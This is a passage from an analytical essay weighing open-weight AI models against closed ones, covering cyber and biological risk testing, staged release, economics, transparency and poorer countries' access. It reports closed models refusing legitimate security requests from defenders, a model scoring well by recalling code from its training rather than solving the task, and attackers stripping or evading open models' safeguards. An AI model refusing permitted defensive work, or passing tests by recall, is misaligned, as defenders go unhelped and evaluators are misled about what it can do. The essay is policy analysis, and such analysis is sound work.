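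Anthropic sells closed models, so it had an interest in this result. Irregular, a security research firm, also tested GLM-5.3. According to Pogorelec's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026), the model refused none of Irregular's 13 multistage attack scenarios and completed three at least once, the firm's best result for an open model. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that it still trailed the leading models. Irregular had first seen this kind of progress in a closed model from December 2025, which suggests that open models lag by about eight months, while the comparison with Mythos Preview suggests a lag of about five months.

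Irregular also had GLM-5.3 look for flaws deliberately planted in open-source code. Pogorelec reports that code the model remembered from training contributed to roughly 80% of the successful runs the firm examined. High scores on familiar code may therefore overstate how well a model finds flaws in unfamiliar software. Irregular has seen closed models rely on remembered code too, so the problem affects estimates of how dangerous open and closed models are more than the gap between them.

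The AI researcher Nathan Lambert replied to Anthropic on 6 October. Nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3 in the month or more since Z.ai published the weights, and Lambert thought this weakened the case for banning open models, Blanco reports. The lack of attributed attacks is some evidence against an immediate wave of them. But a month is a short time for someone to prepare and carry out an attack and for investigators to trace it, and they may never learn which model an attacker ran on a private machine.

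### What a delay is worth to defenders

According to Fasano and colleagues, Anthropic used its lead to give trusted defenders access to Mythos Preview, and they found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before attackers had a comparable model. This fits the 2024 assumption that defenders would have better tools. But users are protected only after someone writes a fix and they install it.

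The value of a few months' delay therefore depends on how fast people update their systems. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a technology company fixes half of its remaining vulnerable computers every two months. After a lag of seven months, about 9% are still exposed, and after four months 25% are. A hospital network that takes a year to fix half its computers still has 67% exposed after seven months and 79% after four. Shortening the lag from seven months to four nearly triples the share of the company's computers that are exposed, while most of the hospital network's are exposed in either case.

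The developer also chooses which defenders get a head start. Baptista and Chen report that, as part of its case for GLM-5.3, Z.ai argued that small security teams and open-source developers should have advanced defensive tools too.

In 2026, for example, OpenAI accidentally launched a cyberattack on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models. Closed models failed to help Hugging Face with its defence, so it used GLM-5.2, according to the newsletter post *Open Models, Open Harnesses, Open Security*, which describes both events. The writer's team had a similar experience when Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol refused its security requests. An earlier post, *When Guardrails Go Wrong*, takes the Hugging Face case as clear evidence that open models make cyber defence easier.

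The case does show that a closed model's safeguards can get in a defender's way when the defender most needs help. Developers of closed models can partly solve this by vetting defenders in advance. OpenAI and Anthropic already require organisations to register before using their most capable hacking models, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. A small team that never expected an attack is less likely to have registered.

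Attackers benefit from the same freedom. Within days of GLM-5.2's release, hackers on Russian-language forums were discussing how easily they could get past its restrictions, a security consultant told Axios (*China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat*, 2026). In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, the blogger joshuasaxe181906 expects open models to help attackers find unknown flaws "in the shadows", but thinks policy has to move beyond trying to deny attackers access.

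These examples don't settle whether wide access helps defenders more than attackers. It probably does for a software company that can scan its code and fix what it finds before shipping, but probably not for an organisation running old equipment that nobody can patch.

Two arguments for open models are in tension. Kapoor and colleagues relied on defenders having a head start, which exists because closed models are ahead and their developers decide who gets them first. Zuckerberg argues for a balance of power in which everyone has models of a similar generation, which would end that head start. Releasing a model to defenders first and to the public later would preserve some of both advantages, provided the interval is long enough for defenders to use it.

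### Biological weapons

The two studies from January 2024 that found models gave no significant advantage over the internet are now mainly of historical interest. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* finds that models have since overtaken PhD-level experts on chemistry and biology tests, and that open models generally lag four to eight months behind closed ones. But these tests don't show how much the models would help a novice make a weapon, which also takes materials and practical laboratory skill.

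In August 2025, OpenAI tried to estimate the worst that someone could do with its open-weight model gpt-oss before releasing it. Its researchers fine-tuned the model to be as capable as possible at dangerous biology and hacking, then compared it with OpenAI's closed model o3 and other developers' open models. The fine-tuned model did worse than o3, which OpenAI had rated below its "High" danger level in both fields. It was at most slightly ahead of other open models in biology, and OpenAI went ahead with the release.

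This was a better test than measuring the model with its safeguards intact. Its comparison with other open models uses a post-AI baseline, so ten releases in a row could each pass while being only slightly more dangerous than the last. Its comparison with o3 is more reassuring because OpenAI had rated o3 against a fixed level of danger. However, that comparison depends on the rating being right, and it applies only to a model that OpenAI's own closed models had already surpassed.

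### Worst-case testing and staged release

In November 2026, Z.ai and Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, published the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a set of rules for strong open models. The framework keeps marginal risk as part of the assessment. It recommends that developers compare a new model with existing tools and closed models, and test it most thoroughly if it is more capable than the best closed models.

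They add that developers should test the most dangerous version a well-resourced person could make by tampering with the weights. The level of ability that counts as dangerous should also be lower than for a closed model, because one skilled team can strip a published model's safeguards and share the result with everyone else.

The framework sorts models into three zones. Developers may publish a green model with ordinary precautions, should restrict a yellow model's release or release it gradually, and should hold back a red one. Tse and colleagues also warn that small increases in risk can compound across releases, and want developers to review the trend periodically.

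That review is important because another part of the framework reintroduces the moving baseline by requiring only light checks for models well below the closed frontier, however dangerous the frontier has become. The red lines should catch the worst cases, since they are defined by unacceptable outcomes rather than by comparison with other models. But developers have a lot of discretion in judging whether a model crosses one, because they must weigh its abilities, its likely users and the defences of the society receiving it.

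Tse and colleagues present GLM-5.3 as an example of gradual release. Vetted security partners tested the model first, then Z.ai offered wider access through its own service, and it published the weights after finishing its safety evaluations. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that the evaluation with partners lasted two weeks. Few organisations can find and fix their flaws that quickly.

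The delay also couldn't stop people from fine-tuning the safeguards away afterwards. Tse and colleagues see more promise in removing hazardous material from the training data, because a model can't easily recover information it was never trained on, although a user can still supply it. That approach suits biology better than hacking, because an attacker needs largely the same knowledge to exploit a flaw as a programmer needs to fix it.

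## Transparency, competition and access for poorer countries

Even a cautious release adds some risk, so the case for open models also depends on what people gain from them. Advocates call published weights a public good, which is largely right in the economic sense. But the term applies only to the files and doesn't show who benefits.

### Weights as a public good

Economists, following Paul Samuelson's 1954 theory, define public goods as non-rival, meaning that one person's use leaves no less for others, and non-excludable, meaning that it is hard to stop people from using them. In the United Nations University report *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods*, Stinckwich, Wong and colleagues (2026) stress that goods can have both properties to varying degrees.

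Published weights are non-rival and non-excludable to a high degree. Copying a file leaves the original intact, and after a release the developer can't keep anyone away from the copies, including fraudsters and makers of abuse images. Economists use "good" for anything people want, so a public good can do a lot of harm.

Computing power is a private good, because chips one customer has rented can't be used by another. A closed model is closer to what economists call a club good, such as a streaming service. Millions of people can use it, but the owner can lock out anyone who doesn't pay or breaks the rules.

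Licences also make some open models partly excludable. Amazon released Ergo, its first open-weight model, on 1 December 2026. Anyone may run, modify and share it for free if they follow a use policy, according to The Rundown AI's *Amazon’s Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026). But a company that sells access to Ergo needs a separate agreement with Amazon if its group takes in more than $20 million a year. The licence mostly restricts law-abiding users such as cloud companies, which were never the danger, because criminals will ignore the use policy.

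Advocates of open models measure a new model's risk against what already exists, and they should measure its benefits the same way. If a new model adds little risk because criminals already have a similar one, it also adds little benefit for everyone else who has that similar model. A release can still be worthwhile if it is cheaper, or better at something harmless, but its developer can't credit it with all the benefits of open AI.

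### Who pays for open models

Private companies usually supply too little of a public good because people can use it without paying. Training a large model costs a lot before anyone uses it. *Economic Incentives of Open Source Foundation Models* describes how closed developers earn the money back through usage fees, subscriptions and charges for customising a model. A developer that gives the weights away can't charge for copies.

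Governments use taxes to fund public goods such as street lighting. Companies fund most of the leading open models, usually because they hope to profit from something else. Amazon can earn money by hosting Ergo on its own chips, and Meta wanted to avoid building on a rival's platform. Kapoor and colleagues note that open developers also generally don't see the user feedback and usage logs that closed developers use to improve their models.

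The supply of open models depends on companies' business plans, which can change, as Meta's did. People who have downloaded a model can keep it, but they have no guarantee that later models will also be open.

### The Digital Public Goods Alliance's standard

The Digital Public Goods Alliance, a UN-backed body founded in 2019, uses a much stricter definition of a public good than economists do. It certifies software, data and other digital products that meet nine requirements, including an open licence, protection of privacy, design that avoids harm, and relevance to the UN's development goals.

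The Alliance began accepting AI systems in 2025. Developers have to publish the weights, the code, and all the data they used to train and test the system (Mirón Torres, 2025, *AI systems as digital public goods*). They also have to document how they tested for bias, security problems and other risks. Mirón Torres, the Alliance's chief technology officer, concedes that open data is "a high bar".

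Most leading open-weight models would fail because their developers withhold the training data. Meta's Muse Glimmer has a suitable licence but no published data. Ergo's conditions for hosting companies would probably disqualify it even if Amazon published its data. The Alliance had 241 certified products at the start of 2026. However, in their June report, Stinckwich and colleagues describe only a few AI systems with tentative approval, and according to a foreword, none has formal recognition.

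Some critics of the Digital Public Goods Alliance's standard would rather describe degrees of openness than set a single pass mark, and would allow controlled access to sensitive data. Replying for the Alliance in *Navigating Alignment in AI Systems as DPGs*, Gimpel and Mirón Torres (2026) argue that a looser rule would "quietly chip away" at what defines a digital public good. They accept that some useful systems trained on sensitive data can't qualify today, and the Alliance is reviewing the data rule.

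How much the missing data matters depends on the use. It matters little to a shopkeeper who wants a free translation tool, but a lot to an auditor who wants to know why a model treats some welfare claimants worse than others. Tse and colleagues favour removing hazardous material before training, and open data would also let outsiders check whether a developer had done so.

### What outsiders can study

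Researchers who have a model's weights can study its internal workings as well as its answers. They can repeat an experiment years later on exactly the same model, whereas developers of closed models regularly retire them. Some research needs a model without safety filters. Kapoor and colleagues cite a 2022 study that simulated how people behave online, including their abusive writing, which most closed models would have suppressed.

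A model's weights don't show where the training data came from, who labelled it and for what pay, how much energy training used, or what happened once people started using the model. Researchers also need the training data to find out whether a model exaggerates the biases in it, and whether the model solved a test or had already seen the answers. The security firm Irregular ran into this second problem with GLM-5.3.

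A company can publish its weights and be secretive about everything else. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities started in 2023, scores companies out of 100 for what they disclose. The 10 developers in the first edition averaged 37. Developers of major open models tended to score higher than developers of closed ones, and *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* cites this as evidence for openness.

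By the December 2025 edition, it was harder to argue that open developers are more transparent. The five open-weight developers still scored higher on average than the eight closed ones, but Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) puts three of the best-known, Alibaba (26 points), DeepSeek (32) and Meta, in the bottom half. Meta's score fell from 60 to 31 in a year, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*. Among the six companies in every main edition, Meta dropped from first place to fifth, while Anthropic, a closed developer, rose from fifth to second.

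IBM, which publishes its Granite models, scored 95, which alone adds 19 points to an average of five companies. Companies that sell only to other businesses also scored much higher than the rest, so their customers' demands may explain some of the gap between open and closed developers. The researchers made several indicators stricter in 2025, so the fall in the overall average from 58 to about 40 doesn't show that companies became that much less transparent.

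The index doesn't measure what people can learn by testing a model's weights. Anyone with enough computing power can examine DeepSeek's models for bias, however little DeepSeek discloses. Publishing weights allows such testing but doesn't seem to make companies disclose more.

Scientists use open models heavily. Dunivin (2026), in *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?*, searched 21 million scientific articles for language models that the researchers had used, not just mentioned. Among papers from the first half of 2026 that used a single model family, 44% used an open-weight one. OpenAI's GPT family also accounted for 44%, down from 81% in 2023.

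Dunivin finds that Chinese models account for the recent growth in scientists' use of open models. After adjusting for other differences between the papers, he estimates that Chinese open models appeared in 37% of papers with authors at Chinese institutions and 9% of papers with no visible link to China. Other open models were slightly more common in the second group. Price, quality and language may therefore matter more to scientists than openness for its own sake. Other scientists can still rerun the experiments, whatever the reason for choosing an open model.

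### Prices and actual use

Open weights can lower prices because any hosting company may offer the same model, so hosts have to compete. A start-up can build a product without paying to train a model, and if its host raises prices, it can switch hosts without changing models.

Nagle and Yue (2025), in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, measured prices and use on OpenRouter, a service that offers hundreds of open and closed models through one account. Their data run from May to September 2025 and cover just under 1% of the market for running language models. Closed models cost about six times as much as open ones on average, yet handled 80% of the tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write) and brought in over 95% of the revenue. When released, open models achieved about 90% of the closed models' benchmark scores, and they usually caught up within 13 weeks, down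 from 27 a year earlier.

They then looked for customers who had picked a closed model when an open one was cheaper and better on benchmarks. Switching them all would have saved between $104 million and $146 million on OpenRouter in 2025. Their preferred estimate, which scales these savings up to the whole market, is $24.8 billion.

Most of this figure is money that customers could have saved by switching to open models but chose not to, so it isn't a good measure of what open models are worth. The estimate leaves out the cost of switching, which can be high for a company that has built its software around one model. Customers may also be paying for reliability, legal assurances or abilities that benchmarks miss, in which case some of the savings aren't real. Nagle and Yue acknowledge that they can't separate these explanations. Nagle is chief economist of the Linux Foundation, which promotes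 open software. However, the estimate also leaves out what people gain from adapting open models, which could be larger than the savings.

Use of open models on OpenRouter has grown greatly since then. By mid-2026, open-weight models handled 69% of the tokens that the investor Tunguz could classify as open or closed. In the week to 22 November, the service processed 210 trillion tokens, up from about 7 trillion a year earlier, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter for 30th Straight Week* (2026). One DeepSeek model handled 31% of that week's tokens.

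Closed models do better when measured by spending. *Chinas Große Sprachmodelle bauen ihren Vorsprung bei der API-Nutzung aus* (陈, 2026) reports that programming is the largest category of spending on OpenRouter, and that Claude Opus 5.5, a closed model, took 22% of that money, more than twice the share of its nearest Chinese rival, Kimi K3.1 Pro. *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens on the service, also found that open models do large amounts of cheap work while closed models do the work people pay most for. OpenRouter's figures are a poor guide to the market as a whole, because the service attracts customers who like to switch models and the figures leave out ChatGPT and other chatbots, as well as models that people run themselves.

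Open models can also help people who never use them, by forcing closed developers to compete. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) finds that each major open release led to measurable price cuts by closed rivals, and that a standard index of market concentration, which is 10,000 for a monopoly, fell from 4,558 to 2,086. That is equivalent to a market going from about two equal-sized companies to about five. Prices were already falling quickly as the technology improved, so closed developers might have made some of the cuts anyway.

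### What Ergo costs

A low price alone doesn't settle which model is the better buy. Amazon (2026) reports that on its own programming test, Ergo completed 65.4% of tasks at an average cost of $1.41 a task, while Claude Opus 5.5 completed 85.3%. Amazon puts Ergo's cost at a tenth of Opus's, implying about $14 a task for Opus. Per completed task, that comes to roughly $2.20 for Ergo and $16.50 for Opus.

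But someone usually has to check the work, and Ergo's needs checking more often. If each attempt costs the same amount to check, Ergo remains cheaper until a check costs about $40. A check by a senior programmer in California could easily cost more than that, while one in Nairobi may cost much less, so Ergo may be a better deal where wages are low. This calculation somewhat favours Ergo because it assumes that Ergo can succeed by trying again, when a model that fails a hard task once will often fail it again.

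The size of the gap also depends on the test. Ergo beat Opus by 74.2% to 71.3% on DeepSWE, a public programming test, but scored 20.5% to Opus's 60.1% on Amazon's test of very long tasks. Differences like this could explain some of the apparent waste that Nagle and Yue found, because paying for Opus might look wasteful to a customer who saw only the public test.

Ergo has 1.1 trillion parameters, and Amazon has optimised it for its own chips. Other companies can run it, but it's unclear how easily, according to a TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *Amazon Releases Its First Open-Weight Model 'Ergo'* (2026). Few customers own enough hardware for a model this size, so most will have to rent access to it from a host. Amazon's $20 million rule lets it influence which large hosts can compete with it. Giving away the model may therefore increase competition between models while strengthening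 a company that already sells chips and cloud computing.

Customers also can't assume that every host sells the same thing. *You Cannot Pick a Provider From the Price List* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) tested six open models on competing hosts and found large differences in quality, speed and availability. One host's version of a model was almost normal on knowledge questions but failed badly at multi-step reasoning. Higher prices reliably bought speed, but not quality. Customers benefit fully from competition between hosts only if they test what they are buying.

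### Adapting a model to a neglected language

The strongest argument for open weights in poorer countries is that local people can adapt a model without waiting for a foreign company to take an interest. A health service, for example, could adapt one to answer nurses' questions in a language the big developers have neglected.

The service first needs to download a model. One with 8 billion parameters is about 16 gigabytes in a common format and takes three and a half hours to download at a steady 10 megabits a second. Downloading Ergo would take about 20 days. The service will probably choose the small model, which can run on one good computer. That model can work in a clinic without reliable internet, and patients' records never have to leave the building.

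Next, the service needs text in the local language, which may be the hardest part. English makes up 57% of the data shared on Hugging Face, but only 18.5% of the world's people speak it, according to *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (2026). Arabic-only datasets make up 0.2%. A language with far fewer speakers and little written material online will have even less, so the service may have to pay people to write, translate and check examples.

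The training can be fairly cheap. A method called LoRA leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones, which takes much less computing power than retraining the whole model. But the team then has to test the result with people who know both the language and the medicine. Tse and colleagues warn that even harmless fine-tuning can weaken a model's safeguards, so the team could make its assistant less safe without noticing.

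Free downloads save only a small part of the total cost of using an open model, because staff, data, testing, electricity and repairs cost money every year. A closed chatbot may already answer reasonably well in the local language for a small fee. Open weights are most valuable where no such service exists, the internet is unreliable, or the law requires data to stay in the country.

Tshilidzi Marwala, who heads the United Nations University, writes in his foreword to the June 2026 report that "open" describes a system's licence, while "public good" describes "who it truly benefits". Stinckwich and colleagues interviewed specialists and surveyed 37 people in richer and poorer countries. Participants in countries less prepared for AI cared more about free access, local languages and staff training. The report concludes that without shared computing power and local skills, openness can recreate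 the dependence it is meant to reduce. The survey is too small to show how common these views are, but the concern is consistent with the costs of the health assistant.

The report recommends that public funders support shared computing, local-language data and local testing centres. Gimpel and Mirón Torres focus more on small models built for one task, which are cheaper to run and easier to check. The two approaches work well together, since small models would let a shared computing budget cover more work.

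Lambert and Brand (2026) found in *The ATOM Report* that models with fewer than 10 billion parameters account for about 75% of the Hugging Face downloads they counted. But downloads don't measure how many people use a model, because automated software downloads small models repeatedly, and a company can download a model once and serve it to millions of people. The counts also sort models by where the developer is based, so they don't show how many people in Kenya or Bangladesh use them. There is much better evidence that open weights could help poorer countries than there is about how much they already help.

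### Dependence on Chinese developers

Most of the growth in open models now comes from China. Lambert and Brand counted 1.15 billion downloads of Chinese models by March 2026, compared with 723 million for American and 163 million for European ones. China had overtaken the United States only in the summer of 2025. Alibaba's Qwen family alone had 942 million downloads. In February 2026, 69% of new models built on an open model started from Qwen.

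For a poorer country, relying on Qwen is safer in one respect than relying on a closed American service, because Alibaba can't switch off a copy that a ministry already runs, even if the company's prices, its politics or Chinese law change. That same lack of control makes misuse hard to stop. The ministry can also retrain the model if it dislikes how Qwen handles a political question. Kapoor and colleagues count this ability to retrain among the main benefits of open weights, because otherwise a few developers decide for everyone what a model may say.

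But the ministry still depends on Alibaba for the next version, and a model that nobody updates soon falls behind. The US government has also considered restrictions on Chinese AI companies, which adds to the uncertainty. Nagle expects countries with little money to choose the best open models available, and told Eastwood, in *AI open models have benefits. So why aren't they more widely used?*, that American influence may shrink if all of those models come from China. That is a reason for the United States to fund open models. Poorer countries would gain more from having several suppliers than from replacing a Chinese supplier with an American one.

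Heavy reliance on one family also weakens a benefit that Kapoor and colleagues expected in their 2024 paper. They thought easy customisation would make AI systems more varied and so less likely to all fail in the same way, but thousands of models that start from Qwen can look different and still share its flaws. If Alibaba finds a flaw and publishes a fix, the people who run those models have to install it themselves, and some will never hear about it.
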